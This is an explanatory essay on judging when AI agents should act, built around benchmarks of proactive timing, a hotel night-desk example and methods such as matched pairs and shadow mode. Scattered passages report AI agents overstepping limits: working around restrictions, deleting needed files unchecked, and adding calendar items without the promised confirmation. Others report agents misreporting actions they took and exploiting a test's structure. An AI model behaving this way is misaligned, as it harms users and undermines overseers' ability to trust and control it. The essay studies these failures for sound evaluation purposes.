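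The same model can have a different AUC depending on the definition of sepsis used. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.94 with the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance. If a hospital compares two products by their published AUCs, the difference may therefore come from the definitions rather than the products.

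### Early compared with what?

The definition also determines when timing starts. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. People reading a case description in a survey may be quicker to suspect sepsis than a doctor with a full ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

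Even so, it casts doubt on the reported warning times. At Tufts, the median warning came two hours before onset. If doctors would have treated the patient seven hours before onset, that warning would come five hours after they would have acted, yet it would still be scored as early.

The first version gave even less notice. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning was 0 minutes. The model may not have caused all of that delay, because the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart. A later review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues,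 2026), found an average AUC of 0.65 for this version, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. More than 100 health care organisations were still using this version in August 2025.

Cutting off later data can't correct for patients whose sepsis nobody suspected. Without a culture or antibiotics, they are counted as not having sepsis, so flagging one of them would be scored as a false alarm even though it may have been the model's most useful warning. The CONCERN trial avoided this problem by comparing deaths on units with and without the warning system.

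The hotel's log has the same gap if the manager treats the old clerk's calls as the right answers, because an agent would lose marks for calling a sick guest he had overlooked. To find such cases, the manager would have to follow up with some of the guests nobody had worried about, for instance by asking a random sample of them at breakfast how their night had been.

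## How well do AI agents judge when to act?

Benchmarks of assigned work don't measure how well agents judge when to act, because someone has already decided what needs doing and when to start. Some newer tests let the agent choose when to act, or make it work out an unstated limit. On the clearest test of timing, agents do much better than chance but still make many mistakes. People who tried the same live task made nearly as many.

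### Choosing the moment in a group chat

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests timing almost in isolation. In its benchmark, PITCH, an AI model receives a useful message and decides only when to send it. The night clerk faces the same decision with the coach email.

The researchers recruited 89 people, many of them from universities, who held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four. Each group spent 15 to 25 minutes discussing a research topic or planning something, such as a three-day trip. The participants then reread the chat and wrote messages that could have helped, such as a list of cheap seafood restaurants in Boston. They wrote 384 in total. For each message, members of the group marked the best turn (one person's contribution to the chat) for it to appear, along with the earliest and latest turns at which it would have been useful, or said that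 it should not appear at all. This gave 1,091 judgements. Participants could then see one another's choices and revise their own, but they kept the same ideal turn in 85% of the judgements they revisited.

The test covered fifteen models in 28 set-ups, which differed in how much the models reasoned before answering. In live replay, a model received the conversation one turn at a time and answered at each turn whether to send the message now, and its first yes was final. There were two easier versions. One also showed the model the next five turns, and the other showed it the whole conversation before it chose.

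| Who chose | What they could see | Matched someone's ideal turn | Fell within someone's acceptable window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, on average | The chat so far | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, on average | The chat so far and five more turns | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, on average | The whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Outsiders | The chat so far | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| A random choice of turn | Nothing | 3.7% | 25.5% |

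Once models had seen the whole conversation, they chose when to act about as well as the participants, who had also seen all of it. On average, a model's choice matched the ideal turn chosen by 37% of the group. A participant's choice matched that of 31% of the other members at first, and 41% after they had seen one another's choices. In live replay, a model's choice matched that of only 12% of the group.

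Participants all chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages. For example, one suggestion about snacks suited both the turn when somebody first mentioned food and a much later one when the subject came up again. An exact match is therefore a harsh standard. But 77% of messages had at least one turn that every participant accepted, and in live replay the models found such a turn for only 24% of those messages. So disagreement among participants does not explain most of the drop.

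### Why so many messages came too early

In live replay, the models placed 46.4% of their messages before anyone's window had opened and only 1.0% after everyone's had closed. On average, participants placed messages about halfway through the conversation, while the models sent them just over a quarter of the way through.

The format itself makes early mistakes likely. A model has to say "not yet" at every turn until the right one, and a single mistaken yes settles the matter. If it wrongly says yes with probability q at each turn, and the window opens after n turns, then

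chance of sending too early = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 2.5% and n at 25, the chance is 47%, so a model could give the right answer at 39 out of 40 turns and still send nearly half its messages too early. The formula assumes that mistakes at different turns are independent, which is unlikely, but it shows why a low error rate per turn may still be too high for an agent that monitors a situation over many turns.

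People have the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues paid outsiders to do the live task, and 39.7% of their placements came too early. The outsiders chose ideal turns 23.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for the models, but that difference may only reflect the small sample. The paper gives the number of outsiders' placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another, and either figure leaves a margin of error of at least four or five points. The researchers also discarded data from outsiders who always picked the first available turns, which would have removed some early placements, but they did not filter the models' data this way. The best model set-up, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, scored 32.8% for ideal turns, well above the outsiders. The task seems hard for anyone who joins a stranger's conversation, and some models already seem to do it better than an average person.

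Wang and colleagues also used a language model to sort the recorded reasoning of 13 models. Of the justifications for sending a message, 92.8% were that it was relevant to the current turn, 7.0% were that the moment was good, and 0.14% involved weighing whether to wait. This fits the early placements, because a message about hotels becomes relevant as soon as somebody mentions a hotel, although the group may not be ready to choose one for another twenty turns. But these figures cover only decisions to speak, when a model had little reason to mention waiting, so they are weaker evidence about the many turns at which models kept quiet.

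PITCH also tests waiting to speak much more than it tests staying silent altogether. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgements were that a message should not appear, so a model that always spoke eventually would lose very little. And the participants made the answer key with hindsight. They knew the group would return to the subject of food, which nobody deciding live could be sure of.

### Watching with only a role to go on

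A worker usually gets a role without a list of the events that will need a response. The hotel can tell the clerk to look after the guests, but it cannot tell him in advance that a woman in room 308 will ask about a pharmacy at 2:20. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much worse AI systems perform when nobody names the event beforehand. The study showed the systems videos of people going about their activities, and each system had to decide for itself when to offer help.

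Each system processed the same videos twice, first with instructions that specified what kind of help to give, then with only a standing set of responsibilities. The table gives the F-measure, which falls with both misses and false alarms. The last two columns count responses that did not match any moment when help was needed.

| System | F-measure, told what to look for | F-measure, given only a role | Unmatched responses per minute, told | Unmatched responses per minute, role only |
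|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 42.4% | 33.5% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| ProAgent without its timing training | 30.5% | 28.7% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Claude | 36.2% | 27.9% | 2.05 | 1.53 |
| GPT-6 | 32.4% | 25.7% | 2.49 | 1.32 |
| Gemini | 31.6% | 22.6% | 2.29 | 0.82 |

In ProAgent, the researchers' own system, a small model watches the video and decides only whether to respond, and a larger one works out what to say or do. The researchers trained the small model on more than two million decisions from 20,258 videos, including long stretches when the right decision was to stay silent.

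All five systems timed their help worse when they had only a role. The three commercial models also responded at the wrong moment less often, so they probably scored lower because they missed more of the moments when they should have responded. This is the opposite of the error in PITCH. Models tend to send a message too soon when they have one ready, but may fail to detect that anything needs doing when they have only a general duty to help.

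The commercial models struggled partly because they were slow. They took about 15 to 20 seconds to begin a reply, by which time the useful moment can have passed, while ProAgent took about one second. In a separate test with a small robot, the systems handled 60 live cases, and a visible hazard seems to have made timing much easier. When the robot had to warn of a mistake or danger, ProAgent was off by 1.3 seconds on average and Gemini 3 by 1.6. When it had to approach someone who might want help, ProAgent was off by 2.0 seconds and Gemini 3 by 9.2.

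These tests are closer to the night desk than most benchmarks are, but they still cannot show that the agent's help was worth having, because nothing the system says affects the people in the videos. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that scores on recorded data do not predict how much good an agent will do in use. Measuring that requires comparing what happened after the agent stepped in with what would have happened if it had stayed silent.

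### Limits that nobody states

Sometimes the request is clear, but it is hard to judge how far to go. A user who asks an assistant to delete old files to free up space presumably does not want to lose the only copy of her current project. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) contains 205 such requests, set on a simulated iPhone. The AI agent can discover the unstated requirement by exploring the phone, and it passes only if it meets every item on a short checklist.

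In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's earphones so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. Besides connecting the earphones, the agent has to send the same sound to both earbuds, correct a volume setting that favours one side, and restart the podcast, which stops when the sound setting changes.

When the test appeared in February 2026, the best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. It met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average, so many of its failures were near misses. Labelbox, the company that made the test, added several later models to its leaderboard, *Implicit intelligence* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.2%, but its successor Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 43.9%. Each score could be off by nearly seven points either way, so these results show neither a clear decline nor steady improvement. The leaderboard has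 no scores for the much stronger models released since then.

The pass rates are a poor guide to how often an assistant would fail with ordinary requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter used a program that kept making a scenario harder until a leading model failed it, and they threw out any scenario that every model passed. This selection keeps scores low. They also did not let the agents ask the user anything, so an assistant could not check before deleting a file, even where asking might have been the best decision.

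In one case, a user asks an agent to delete old interview recordings. Four of the six are old enough to delete under the user's rules, but two of those are still needed for unfinished tasks. Labelbox reports that the stronger models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, deleted all four without checking the user's reminders, which they could have found. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored only 30.2% overall, checked the reminders and deleted only the two recordings that nobody needed.

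### Initiative over several days

A real assistant works with the same person for weeks, so each mistake affects how much that person trusts it next time. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym to test agents in this kind of ongoing relationship. It has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, in which a language model plays the user. Besides making requests, the user has needs that the agent must infer. Some of these require no action because the problem has gone away or somebody has already dealt with it.

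The test scores three abilities separately: doing useful work correctly, putting urgent work first and leaving the rest for later, and going only as far as the user wants. The user may want the agent to prepare something quietly, suggest it or carry it out.

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine models and the software that runs them. Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 65.1 out of 100 for useful work, but it put work off correctly only 51.7% of the time and went as far as the user wanted only 52.4% of the time. Every other model put work off correctly less than 20% of the time. Scores for useful work correlated only weakly with scores for the other two abilities (0.31 and 0.34). When GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned for longer, its score for useful work rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but it became no better at respecting the user's limits.

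The researchers also asked 30 people to judge written scenarios. In one, a user tells the agent to get her confirmation before adding anything to her calendar. It does so on the second day, but on the fourth day it adds a study session without asking. The session is correct and doesn't conflict with anything. Even so, participants' trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale in such cases, and recovered by only 1.27 points when the agent went back to asking. The language models that graded trust in the main test penalized such lapses less, and their ratings mostly followed how well the agent had done the work. A hotel that used such a model to review its night agent might never learn that the agent was overstepping.

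The same people accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time when it competed with what the user was doing, but they accepted overnight help 97.8% of the time, even if it needed correcting in the morning. They were reading about an invented user, so their reactions might be stronger or weaker if they used the agent themselves.

Programmers face a similar problem with coding agents, some of which now start work on a schedule or when something changes in the code. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, propose three measures of initiative for them, but have no results yet. At each decision point the agent can notify the programmer, ask a question, draft some work or stay silent. The first measure is the average quality of these choices, with partial credit for reasonable alternatives. The second checks whether the agent had the right evidence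 for what it said. The third is

learning lift = decision quality with feedback − decision quality without feedback

Suppose two copies of a night agent work the same later shifts, but only one has received the manager's complaint about boiler calls. If that copy scores 0.75 and the other scores 0.65, the learning lift is 0.10.

In an example from Bui and Evangelopoulos, the right choice changes without anyone giving the agent an instruction. A payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its software in two weeks. At first the agent should stay silent, because nothing has broken and the programmer is busy with an emergency. It should speak up later, when the programmer starts work on the checkout page, warnings appear in the tests and the team agrees to make the switch that week. The researchers looked for this kind of judgement in the public documentation of five coding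 agents. They found none that clearly considered how disruptive an interruption would be or treated silence as a choice, though a company may not publish everything its product does.

### Deciding what to find out next

AI systems are already very good at the related skill of choosing what to find out before reaching a conclusion. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in October 2026, in which Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases. They started with limited information, then asked questions and ordered tests one at a time before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the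 time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

To do this, a system has to judge which answer would help most and when it knows enough to stop. That is strong evidence that AI can do more than answer questions that come with all the facts. The clerk needs much the same skill once he is on the phone with the guest in 308.

But in these cases the patient has already come to a doctor, and there is always something to diagnose. The system never has to find one sick person among forty healthy ones, so it cannot raise a false alarm about a healthy person. The patient's condition also stays the same while the system decides what to ask next, whereas a patient on a ward may get worse while the doctor is thinking. MAI-DxO might also be excellent at monitoring a ward, but this study did not test that.

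### Missing context, poor judgement or a habit of acting?

An agent may act at the wrong moment because it knows too little about the situation or because it draws the wrong conclusion from the facts it has. Or its training may have rewarded it for getting things done, so that it prefers to act even when it has good reason to wait. An employer would need to know the cause, because a better handover note helps only if the agent lacked information.

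Missing context explains some failures. In *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 to 44 days of daily records from 42 people and asked 54 models multiple-choice questions about those people's preferences. With only the record of a person's behaviour, the best model scored 55.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score rose to 73.2% when the models also got a profile of the person and a vague summary of the person's survey answers. The questions came from the same survey, so the summary should have helped a good deal, but even the best model got more than a quarter of them wrong.

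In PITCH, seeing the whole conversation helped greatly but seeing five extra turns hardly helped, so knowing a little more about what comes next was not enough. Many of the failures in *Implicit Intelligence* involved facts the agent could have looked up. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures of this kind and found that the agent often acted on what it first saw without checking further. Such an agent lacks context only because it did not look for it, which is a failure of judgement.

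*EnigmaForge* (2026) comes closer to separating facts from judgement. It scores how well a model works out the facts of a story, and whether it then acts on a problem that the story never states. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.919 out of 1 for the facts, the second-best result, but solved only 22.0% of the unstated problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 80.1%, and telling it the question made no difference. Small factual errors may explain part of Opus 5.5's low score, because solving a problem requires getting every fact right as well as taking the right action. But the gap between the two models is large enough to show that knowing most of the facts does not guarantee the right action. Astra's result also shows that a model can learn to notice an unstated problem, at least when everything relevant is in the text.

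The evidence that agents tend to act too readily is mixed. The early messages in PITCH fit that view, as does Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reports that Claude models had mostly worked around restrictions when they should have stopped. But *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found that when stronger models failed at requested tasks, more than half of the failures came from leaving out a necessary step, while weaker models more often took wrong or repeated steps. A general tendency to act too readily would not produce both patterns.

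Some tests also reward eagerness. *Keep It InMind* (2026) checks whether an agent connects something it remembers to a new situation, usually one that concerns health or safety. The paper acknowledges that an agent can earn credit for a useful warning but loses nothing for a needless one. Training a model to do well on such a test could easily make it warn people needlessly.

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training can greatly improve an agent's timing. They compared the same small model before and after it was trained on examples of both responding and staying silent. When the model was told what to look for, its unmatched responses fell from 0.70 to 0.04 a minute and its F-measure rose by 12 points. When it was given only a role, which is the situation most like a job, its F-measure rose by 5 points. The comparison does not show whether ordinary training made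 the model too eager in the first place. To find out, a developer would have to run versions of one model from before and after that training through the same live replay.

Researchers could help separate the other two causes by changing PITCH so that, at each turn, the model rates how welcome the message would be at that moment, as well as saying yes or no. If its ratings were highest inside the participants' window, it would have recognised the right moment but set its threshold too low, and an instruction to wait until it was surer might fix most of the problem. If the ratings were just as high twenty turns too early, the researchers could tell the model what the participants knew about one another and their plans, and see whether the ratings improved.

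## How would one evaluate an agent for a particular role?

The hotel manager has two candidates for the night desk. Marek has worked nights at another hotel, and the other is an AI agent that can read messages, send texts and place calls. She can test both with the same seven steps. Researchers have used most of these steps separately, mainly in medicine and in benchmarks of AI agents. Combining them and applying them to a hotel desk is an inference from that research.

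| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Find out whether the job turns on judging when to act | Reported: interviews recover much of what workers notice. Inference: asking what would go wrong if somebody followed the manual exactly |
| 2. Collect decision points from ordinary shifts and add matched pairs | Reported for AI benchmarks. Inference for hiring |
| 3. Have people who knew the situation set acceptable windows | Reported for group chats |
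| 4. Replay shifts live, without announcing which moments matter | Reported for group chats, and for doctors visited by actors posing as patients |
| 5. Compare the candidate with simple policies | Reported: a policy of doing nothing has outscored a working AI agent |
| 6. Remove the local context and test again | Inference, from experiments that took the situations out of written judgement tests |
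| 7. Run the agent in shadow mode, widen its authority in steps, and audit the times it did nothing | Reported: hospitals use shadow mode. Most rules for widening authority are untested proposals |

### Does the job turn on this skill?

The manager can start by interviewing the old clerk with the critical decision method, focusing on nights when he held back. She might ask when he last nearly woke her and what stopped him. She should also ask about things he overlooked. *On paper it was a surgical success*, an interview study of specialist medical care, collected 25 cases in which the patient's circumstances had shaped the treatment and 9 in which people realised afterwards that they had overlooked those circumstances. In 96% of the first group, interviewees could name the sign that had alerted them. Such signs are useful material for a test.

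Next, she can give a good clerk and an average one the same night's messages. If both clerks handle the messages alike, the difference between them is probably something else, such as speed or charm. If the good clerk would have woken her half as often without missing anything, the job depends on knowing when to act.

Finally, someone can go through last week's log and check what would have happened if the written procedures had been followed to the letter. If nothing would have gone wrong, an ordinary test of those procedures is enough. Where a rule would decide the case, writing it down also takes less work than testing for judgement. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three AI models cases in which a written policy determined whether to act or ask first, and they chose correctly 97% to 100% of the time.

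### Collecting ordinary nights and matched pairs

The manager picks thirty nights at random from last year's log. If she chose the nights people remember, most would contain an emergency, and a candidate who always suspected one would score very well. At twenty messages a night, she gets 600 decision points. Suppose 20 of them, or 3.3%, needed action. Tang and colleagues recommend reporting this base rate before any other result, because the scores are hard to interpret without it.

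Twenty cases are too few to show what a candidate is responding to, so she adds matched pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair have the same message but differ in one fact, which the candidate can find in the handover note, the bookings or the log.

| Message | Version that needs action | Version that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A guest asks for an open pharmacy | Her husband was leaning on her arm after dinner | She mentioned after dinner that her new shoes had given her a blister |
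| The boiler reports low pressure | The engineer's note says the backup pump has failed | The engineer's note says the backup pump is working |
| A guest complains about voices in the corridor | The wedding party's taxi has cancelled | The taxi is due in ten minutes |
| The coach party will arrive at 6:00 | The cook starts at 7:00 | The cook starts at 5:00 |

Matched pairs of scenarios can reveal when a candidate scores well for the wrong reasons. DelegationBench contains 156 short scenarios in which a model must act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that checked only for certain words and phrases. It agreed with the human judges on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten AI models achieved. But its decision changed between the two scenarios in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs (19%), while the models' decisions changed in 46%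 to 71% of them. The rule had an unfair advantage, because Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios, in order to make this point. The result still shows that a policy can often agree with human judges while ignoring most of what matters.

A pair should count as right only if the candidate handles both versions correctly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, scored AI agents this way on 263 pairs of tasks, such as rebooking a flight. Always acting gets one version of every pair right and the other wrong, so it scores zero, and so does always refusing. For an agent that acts at random with probability p,

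share of pairs right = p × (1 − p)

which is never more than 25%. The best of the 17 models they tested scored 59.5%, though developers have since released stronger ones. The top two were almost level for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 90.5% of the cases where it should have acted and 65.4% of those where it should have held back, while Claude Opus 4.7 managed 76.5% and 79.0%. The manager should therefore also look at the two kinds of error separately.

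It is hard to change only one fact. Pochampally reviewed the 24 pairs meant to vary only the stakes or whether an action could be undone, and found that 13 also changed something else. Excluding those 13 reduced one model's apparent response to higher stakes from 41.7 percentage points to 12.0 and raised another's to 100. Somebody who did not write the hotel's pairs should check them. It would also help to include a few pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the room number, because a candidate who reacts to every change would otherwise look perceptive.

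### Deciding what counts as right

The old clerk, the evening receptionist and the manager then separately mark each decision point. As in PITCH, they give the earliest and latest acceptable moments for a response, or say that none was needed. It would be fairer for them to do this first with only the information available at the time, and again after learning how the night ended. The first set is for scoring candidates, and the second helps the manager estimate how much harm a miss does.

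She should keep their disagreements in the scoring. If two of the three would have called room 308, a candidate who calls could get two-thirds of a point and one who waits a third. The three students who judged DelegationBench's scenarios split two to one on 70 of the 156, and one model's measured agreement varied by as much as 25 points depending on which student's answers were used as the key. With a single judge, much of the score may therefore reflect that judge's habits. When the question is how readily to wake the manager, though, her habits are part of what the clerk has to learn, so her opinion could reasonably count for more.

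### Running the test

During the test, the candidate receives every message in order, including the dull ones, and nobody asks the candidate what to do. The candidate has the log, the bookings and a working telephone. Somebody has to play the guests and the manager, because the candidate may make calls that the old clerk never made, and there are no recorded replies to those.

A written question would take much less work, but it can give the wrong answer. Every model in DelegationBench stopped to ask the user less often when doing the task than when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. An employer who relied on the first figure would expect a far more cautious assistant. The two settings differed in several ways, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

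The manager should also score the candidate on what the telephone records show, regardless of what the candidate reports. In 2.6% of the cases where Liu and colleagues' agents should not have taken an action, the agent took it and then said it had not. People's records have the same problem. Some medical researchers send actors to doctors as patients without telling the doctors who the actors are. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* cites findings from such visits that nearly a third of the physical examination steps in the doctors' notes never took place.

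Comparing an agent's score with that of a simple policy, such as doing nothing, shows how much the score means. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Some of the requests were impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so an agent that returned nothing got credit for leaving the bookings alone. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark appeared, passed 35%. The benchmark's retail tasks are less vulnerable. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing passes only 5 of 115. The comparison matters even more on the hotel's ordinary nights, when doing nothing is right 97% of the time.

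These invented results cover the 600 ordinary decision points and 40 matched pairs. In the error total, one miss counts as much as twenty false alarms.

| Candidate or policy | Misses, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 580 | Total cost | Pairs right, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wake the manager | 0 | 580 | 580 | 0 |
| Never act | 20 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Follow the binder to the letter | 11 | 70 | 290 | 5 |
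| A new clerk with the binder | 8 | 45 | 205 | 14 |
| The AI agent | 4 | 30 | 110 | 27 |
| The AI agent without local context | 5 | 32 | 132 | 3 |

The AI agent is clearly better than the new clerk. Over thirty nights it had 16 hits and 30 false alarms, or about one and a half interventions a night.

The last row comes from the sixth step, in which the manager removes the handover notes, the boiler's history and everything else particular to this hotel, then repeats the test with only the messages. On the ordinary nights the agent does nearly as well as before, so those nights hardly measure its use of local context. Anyone could probably have recognised most of their 20 urgent messages. The pairs do measure it, because without the deciding fact the two versions are identical, and the agent can get both right only by responding differently to the same information. If it still got 27 pairs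 right, the versions would have to differ in some way that nobody had noticed.

An unchanged score could also mean that this agent ignores local facts that a better candidate would use. The manager can check by testing the old clerk on pairs from nights he did not work. If the facts help him but make no difference to the agent, the test is sound and the agent is ignoring them.

### Testing Marek

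Marek cannot use local context until he has learned it. A test on his first day would mostly show that he is new, so the manager should test him twice, once on arrival with only the binder and again after two weeks beside the old clerk. The second test should use different nights. Part of any improvement will come from being used to the test. With several candidates, the manager could estimate how much by testing some of them twice before training starts.

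She also cannot test him on 600 decision points. Three evenings of twenty messages would contain about two that needed action, far too few to judge how often he misses things. Adding six paired messages to each evening would help, but about 14% of the messages would then need action, more than four times the usual share, and he might start to expect trouble. The two versions of a pair should fall on different evenings so that he doesn't notice the comparison.

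Unlike a recording, Marek's test can give him the chance to ask questions. If he asks the receptionist at handover whether anyone came in looking unwell, he has found the cue for room 308 by himself and should get credit. After each evening, the manager can also ask what he made of the boiler alert. "It usually comes back" is a better answer than "What alert?" because it shows he noticed the alert. She should wait until then to ask, since asking during the evening would tell him that the alert mattered.

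He will know he is being watched, and he may be less alert at four in the morning in his third month. If the staff have agreed beforehand to occasional checks, the manager could use unannounced visitors, like those sent to the doctors. For example, a friend of the manager could book a room and text the desk at 2:20.

Marek's two weeks of training can also provide evidence. Trainees usually watch and then hear what the experienced worker did, so they can easily believe they would have done the same. If Marek writes down his own decision before the old clerk acts, he is in effect working in shadow mode.

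### Testing the AI agent

The AI agent needs the cues that the old clerk got from the lobby and the receptionist. If it receives only text messages, its failure to call room 308 is weak evidence about its judgement. The manager could test it once with these cues typed into the log and once with only the information it would have on the job. If it does well only in the first test, the hotel needs a better way to record what people see, or a person in the lobby.

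An agent can see a cue and still fail to act on it. In some of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had seen the reason and carried on.

Unlike Marek, the agent can go through all thirty nights as often as the manager likes, so she can see how consistent it is. When Pochampally gave each scenario to each model five times, the share of scenarios that got five identical answers ranged from 53% to 94% across models. An agent that calls room 308 in four runs out of five would leave about one such guest in five without a call. But if she runs 30 urgent cases ten times, she has still tested the agent on only 30 situations, not 300.

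Small details of the set-up also affect an agent more than they would a person. One of Pochampally's models was asked the same question in five equivalent formats, and how often it chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points. The hotel should therefore test the agent with the instructions and tools it will use at work, and try a few rewordings to see whether its decisions stay the same.

A good result can also go out of date. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a single test before launch is not enough, because suppliers release new models and organisations change their instructions and documents. A new version may be better at some parts of the job and worse at others. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of successive models, the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families improved at carrying out tasks but got worse at holding back, while Claude and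 Gemini improved mainly at holding back. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation whenever the model, its instructions, its sources or its permissions change. The hotel could rerun its matched pairs overnight after each change, keeping some hidden from the supplier so that nobody can tune the agent to them.

An AI agent may also behave differently once it works out how a test operates. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes one that had to write a program for CoreWars, a game in which programs fight one another. The agent recognised that its program would play 100 rounds against each opponent and could keep its memory between rounds. It wrote a program that tried two stock strategies, then used whichever had won more often for the remaining rounds. The score was therefore weak evidence of whether the agent could write one strong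 program. A night agent might similarly learn that every test night contains exactly one emergency.

The manager can make this harder by including nights when nothing happens, varying the number of urgent messages and clearing the agent's memory between runs. She can also compare how the agent behaves in the test with how it handles live messages of the same kind. If it is much more careful in the test, she should trust the live record.

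### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the AI agent receives the desk's live messages and records what it would do, while a person runs the desk. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls this silent evaluation and defines it as testing a system in its intended setting without affecting patients' care. Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service tested software this way that checks chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists and doctors could not see the results, and the team reviewed them later to decide how to configure the software.

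Live messages reveal problems that a tidy recording hides. *The Integrator Advantage*, a 2026 guide for smaller companies, calls shadow mode "the most important discipline" and lists such problems as missing data, needless escalations and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. At the hotel, the agent might rely on a breakfast list that the clerk corrects every night without mentioning it.

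Shadow mode still cannot show whether the agent's help would have done any good, because nobody receives it. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, grade the evidence for AI systems that keep online services running. They rank replays of real incidents below shadow running because replays keep the benefit of hindsight. They give their highest grade only to controlled comparisons in live use. Of the 22 systems they reviewed, only two could make changes, and neither had evidence of the highest grade.

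Even in medicine, where shadow mode is familiar, the practice varies. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists on how to run shadow-mode trials. The researcher Melissa McCradden's group is working on guidelines and wants these trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

### Widening its authority

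After shadow mode, the manager can give the AI agent one kind of decision at a time. Weber and Taneja propose four stages for each skill. The agent first only observes, then drafts work in isolation for a person to review in full, then prepares actions that a person must approve before they take effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Moving up a stage requires evidence and a recorded human decision, but the agent moves down automatically if the quality of its work falls. For example, it might rearrange breakfasts alone by March and still need approval to text guests.

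Tang and colleagues suggest separate permissions for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, contacting people outside and making irreversible commitments. That order suits most of the desk's work but works poorly in emergencies. Waking the manager can't be undone, but it is the safest thing an unsure agent can do, so the agent should probably be allowed to do it from the first night, even while it needs approval to send a guest an apology.

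The hotel should also decide in advance what would make it reduce the agent's autonomy. If the agent overlooks a sick guest, for example, the hotel might return all decisions about guests' health to shadow mode but leave the agent's breakfast duties unchanged. To find out whether the agent's help is worth having, the manager could randomise some harmless choices, such as whether the agent sends a follow-up text after a noise complaint, and compare how satisfied the guests are.

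Weber and Taneja's condition for promotion has two weaknesses. It requires the agent's correction rate to be low and also lower than it was three review periods earlier. Read literally, this means an agent that never needed correcting could not advance. More seriously, the rate counts only corrections to things the agent produced. When the agent overlooks room 308, it produces nothing to correct, so the manager has to look separately at the times it did nothing. Weber and Taneja's small pilot measured the quality of written answers and did not test the rules for promotion.

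### How many cases would be enough?

Suppose the AI agent handles 300 messages that need action and misses none. It may still have a miss rate above zero and have been lucky. If its true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

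*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact form. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who report operations without complications use the short form when the series has more than 30 patients. With 300 cases, the limit is 1%. If 3.3% of messages are such cases, the desk has to receive about 9,100 messages to get 300.

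| Cases needing action, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Messages needed | Nights at twenty messages each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 1,800 | 91 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 152 |
| 300 | 1% | 9,100 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,300 | 1,515 |

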